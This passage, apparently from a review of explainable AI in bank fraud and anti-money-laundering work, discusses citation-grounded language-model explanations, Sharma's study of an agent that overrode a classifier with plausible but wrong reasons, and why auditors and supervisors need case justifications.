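| Escalations that were correct (%) | 31 | 49 | 53 |

The middle column also includes basic checks on citations and figures. Retrieval produced most of the improvement in citations, while the removal test brought a larger gain in how well the answers followed the evidence. The full system still failed the removal test about a quarter of the time. An investigator reading one of those answers would see real evidence and reasonably assume that the recommendation depended on it.

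The last row shows that valid citations don't guarantee correct recommendations. With the full system, 98 percent of citations referred to real evidence, but 47 percent of the recommended escalations were wrong. An alert can contain five accurately cited warning signs and still have an innocent cause. These are automatic measurements on synthetic alerts, so they don't show whether the citations would help an investigator spot the wrong recommendations.

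Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, looked more closely at a language model that disagreed with a classifier's verdict. The study used simulated mobile-money payments, so it concerned fraud rather than laundering. Sharma selected 60 payments, half of them fraudulent, with middling classifier scores. For each payment, a language-model agent looked up the details, the classifier's score with its five largest SHAP contributions, the accounts involved, and the most similar known cases. It then gave a verdict with written reasons.

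The agent was right in 39 cases. Treating every score of at least 0.5 as fraud would have given the right answer in 43. The two methods disagreed on eight payments, and the agent was wrong about six of them. In all eight, the classifier indicated fraud, but the agent judged the payment legitimate because it resembled a known legitimate payment more closely than a known fraudulent one.

One of these payments sent about 411,567 units of currency to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The classifier estimated a 68 percent chance of fraud. The agent called that score the strongest evidence and noted that the nine senders might be suspicious. It still cleared the payment, which was fraudulent, because the nearest legitimate example was closer than the nearest fraudulent one.

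Sharma concludes that a coherent rationale was "a source of misplaced confidence", but no people took part in the evaluation, so it did not measure anyone's confidence. The study showed that the agent could argue plausibly for a wrong verdict, and Sharma inferred that a reader might be persuaded. The earlier experiments on wrong advice make that a reasonable concern. Sharma leaves tests with fraud analysts to later work.

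The accuracy comparison is also weak. If the agent and the classifier were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur by chance about 29 percent of the time. The result therefore doesn't establish that agents generally make decisions worse. But the agent's reasons sounded sensible when it was wrong, so a team can't judge an agent by how sensible its reasons sound.

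The agent had the score, the contributions and the account history, but gave too much weight to the closest match. A person might make the same mistake if a display of past cases showed one very similar payment that had turned out to be harmless.

### Reasons for the file

Explanations might be worth having even if they made investigators neither faster nor more accurate, because investigators have to justify their recommendations to colleagues and sometimes to an auditor. At the bank Gerlings and Constantiou studied, investigators write a comment in ordinary language whenever they close an alert. The alerts that the model closed carried only a score, which would not satisfy an auditor or regulator who asked for the reason.

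*Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) reports that a bank must be able to explain how its systems work, both internally and to its financial supervisor. The supervisor it describes judges case by case whether an explanation is sufficient, rather than defining this in advance. A bank may therefore need feature attributions for the people who check its models, even if investigators never look at them. A data scientist at the bank Gerlings and Constantiou studied said that the explanation they had would suit an audit but would not be useful to investigators.

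The reason for a score also differs from the reason for a report. For the customer who deposited $9,000 in cash several times, a feature attribution could show that deposits near the threshold raised the score, but the investigator has to explain why she suspects the customer of trying to avoid the reporting rule. If the customer owns a restaurant that takes in about $9,000 every weekend, the attribution stays the same but the case for a report becomes much weaker.

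No published study appears to have measured whether model explanations help investigators write better justifications. The OCBC evaluators came closest by rating how usable the language model's narratives were for an analyst's write-up, but they did not rate a finished case file. The bank staff in Bagashvili's study wrote a company summary with AI help but had no model decision to justify. Torres and colleagues measured whether citations were sound but did not ask investigators to use them.

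This benefit would be easier to test than accuracy because reviewers could grade an investigator's closing note without knowing whether the customer was a launderer. A bank could randomly show explanations for some alerts and ask reviewers to grade the notes without telling them which alerts had explanations. The reviewers could check whether the amounts were right, whether the evidence supported the conclusion, and whether the note dealt with obvious innocent reasons for the activity.

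They would also need to check whether the note contained the investigator's own reasons. A language model can write a complete justification before she has opened the account records. If she pastes it into the file, an auditor will find a clear explanation that may have little to do with why she made the decision.
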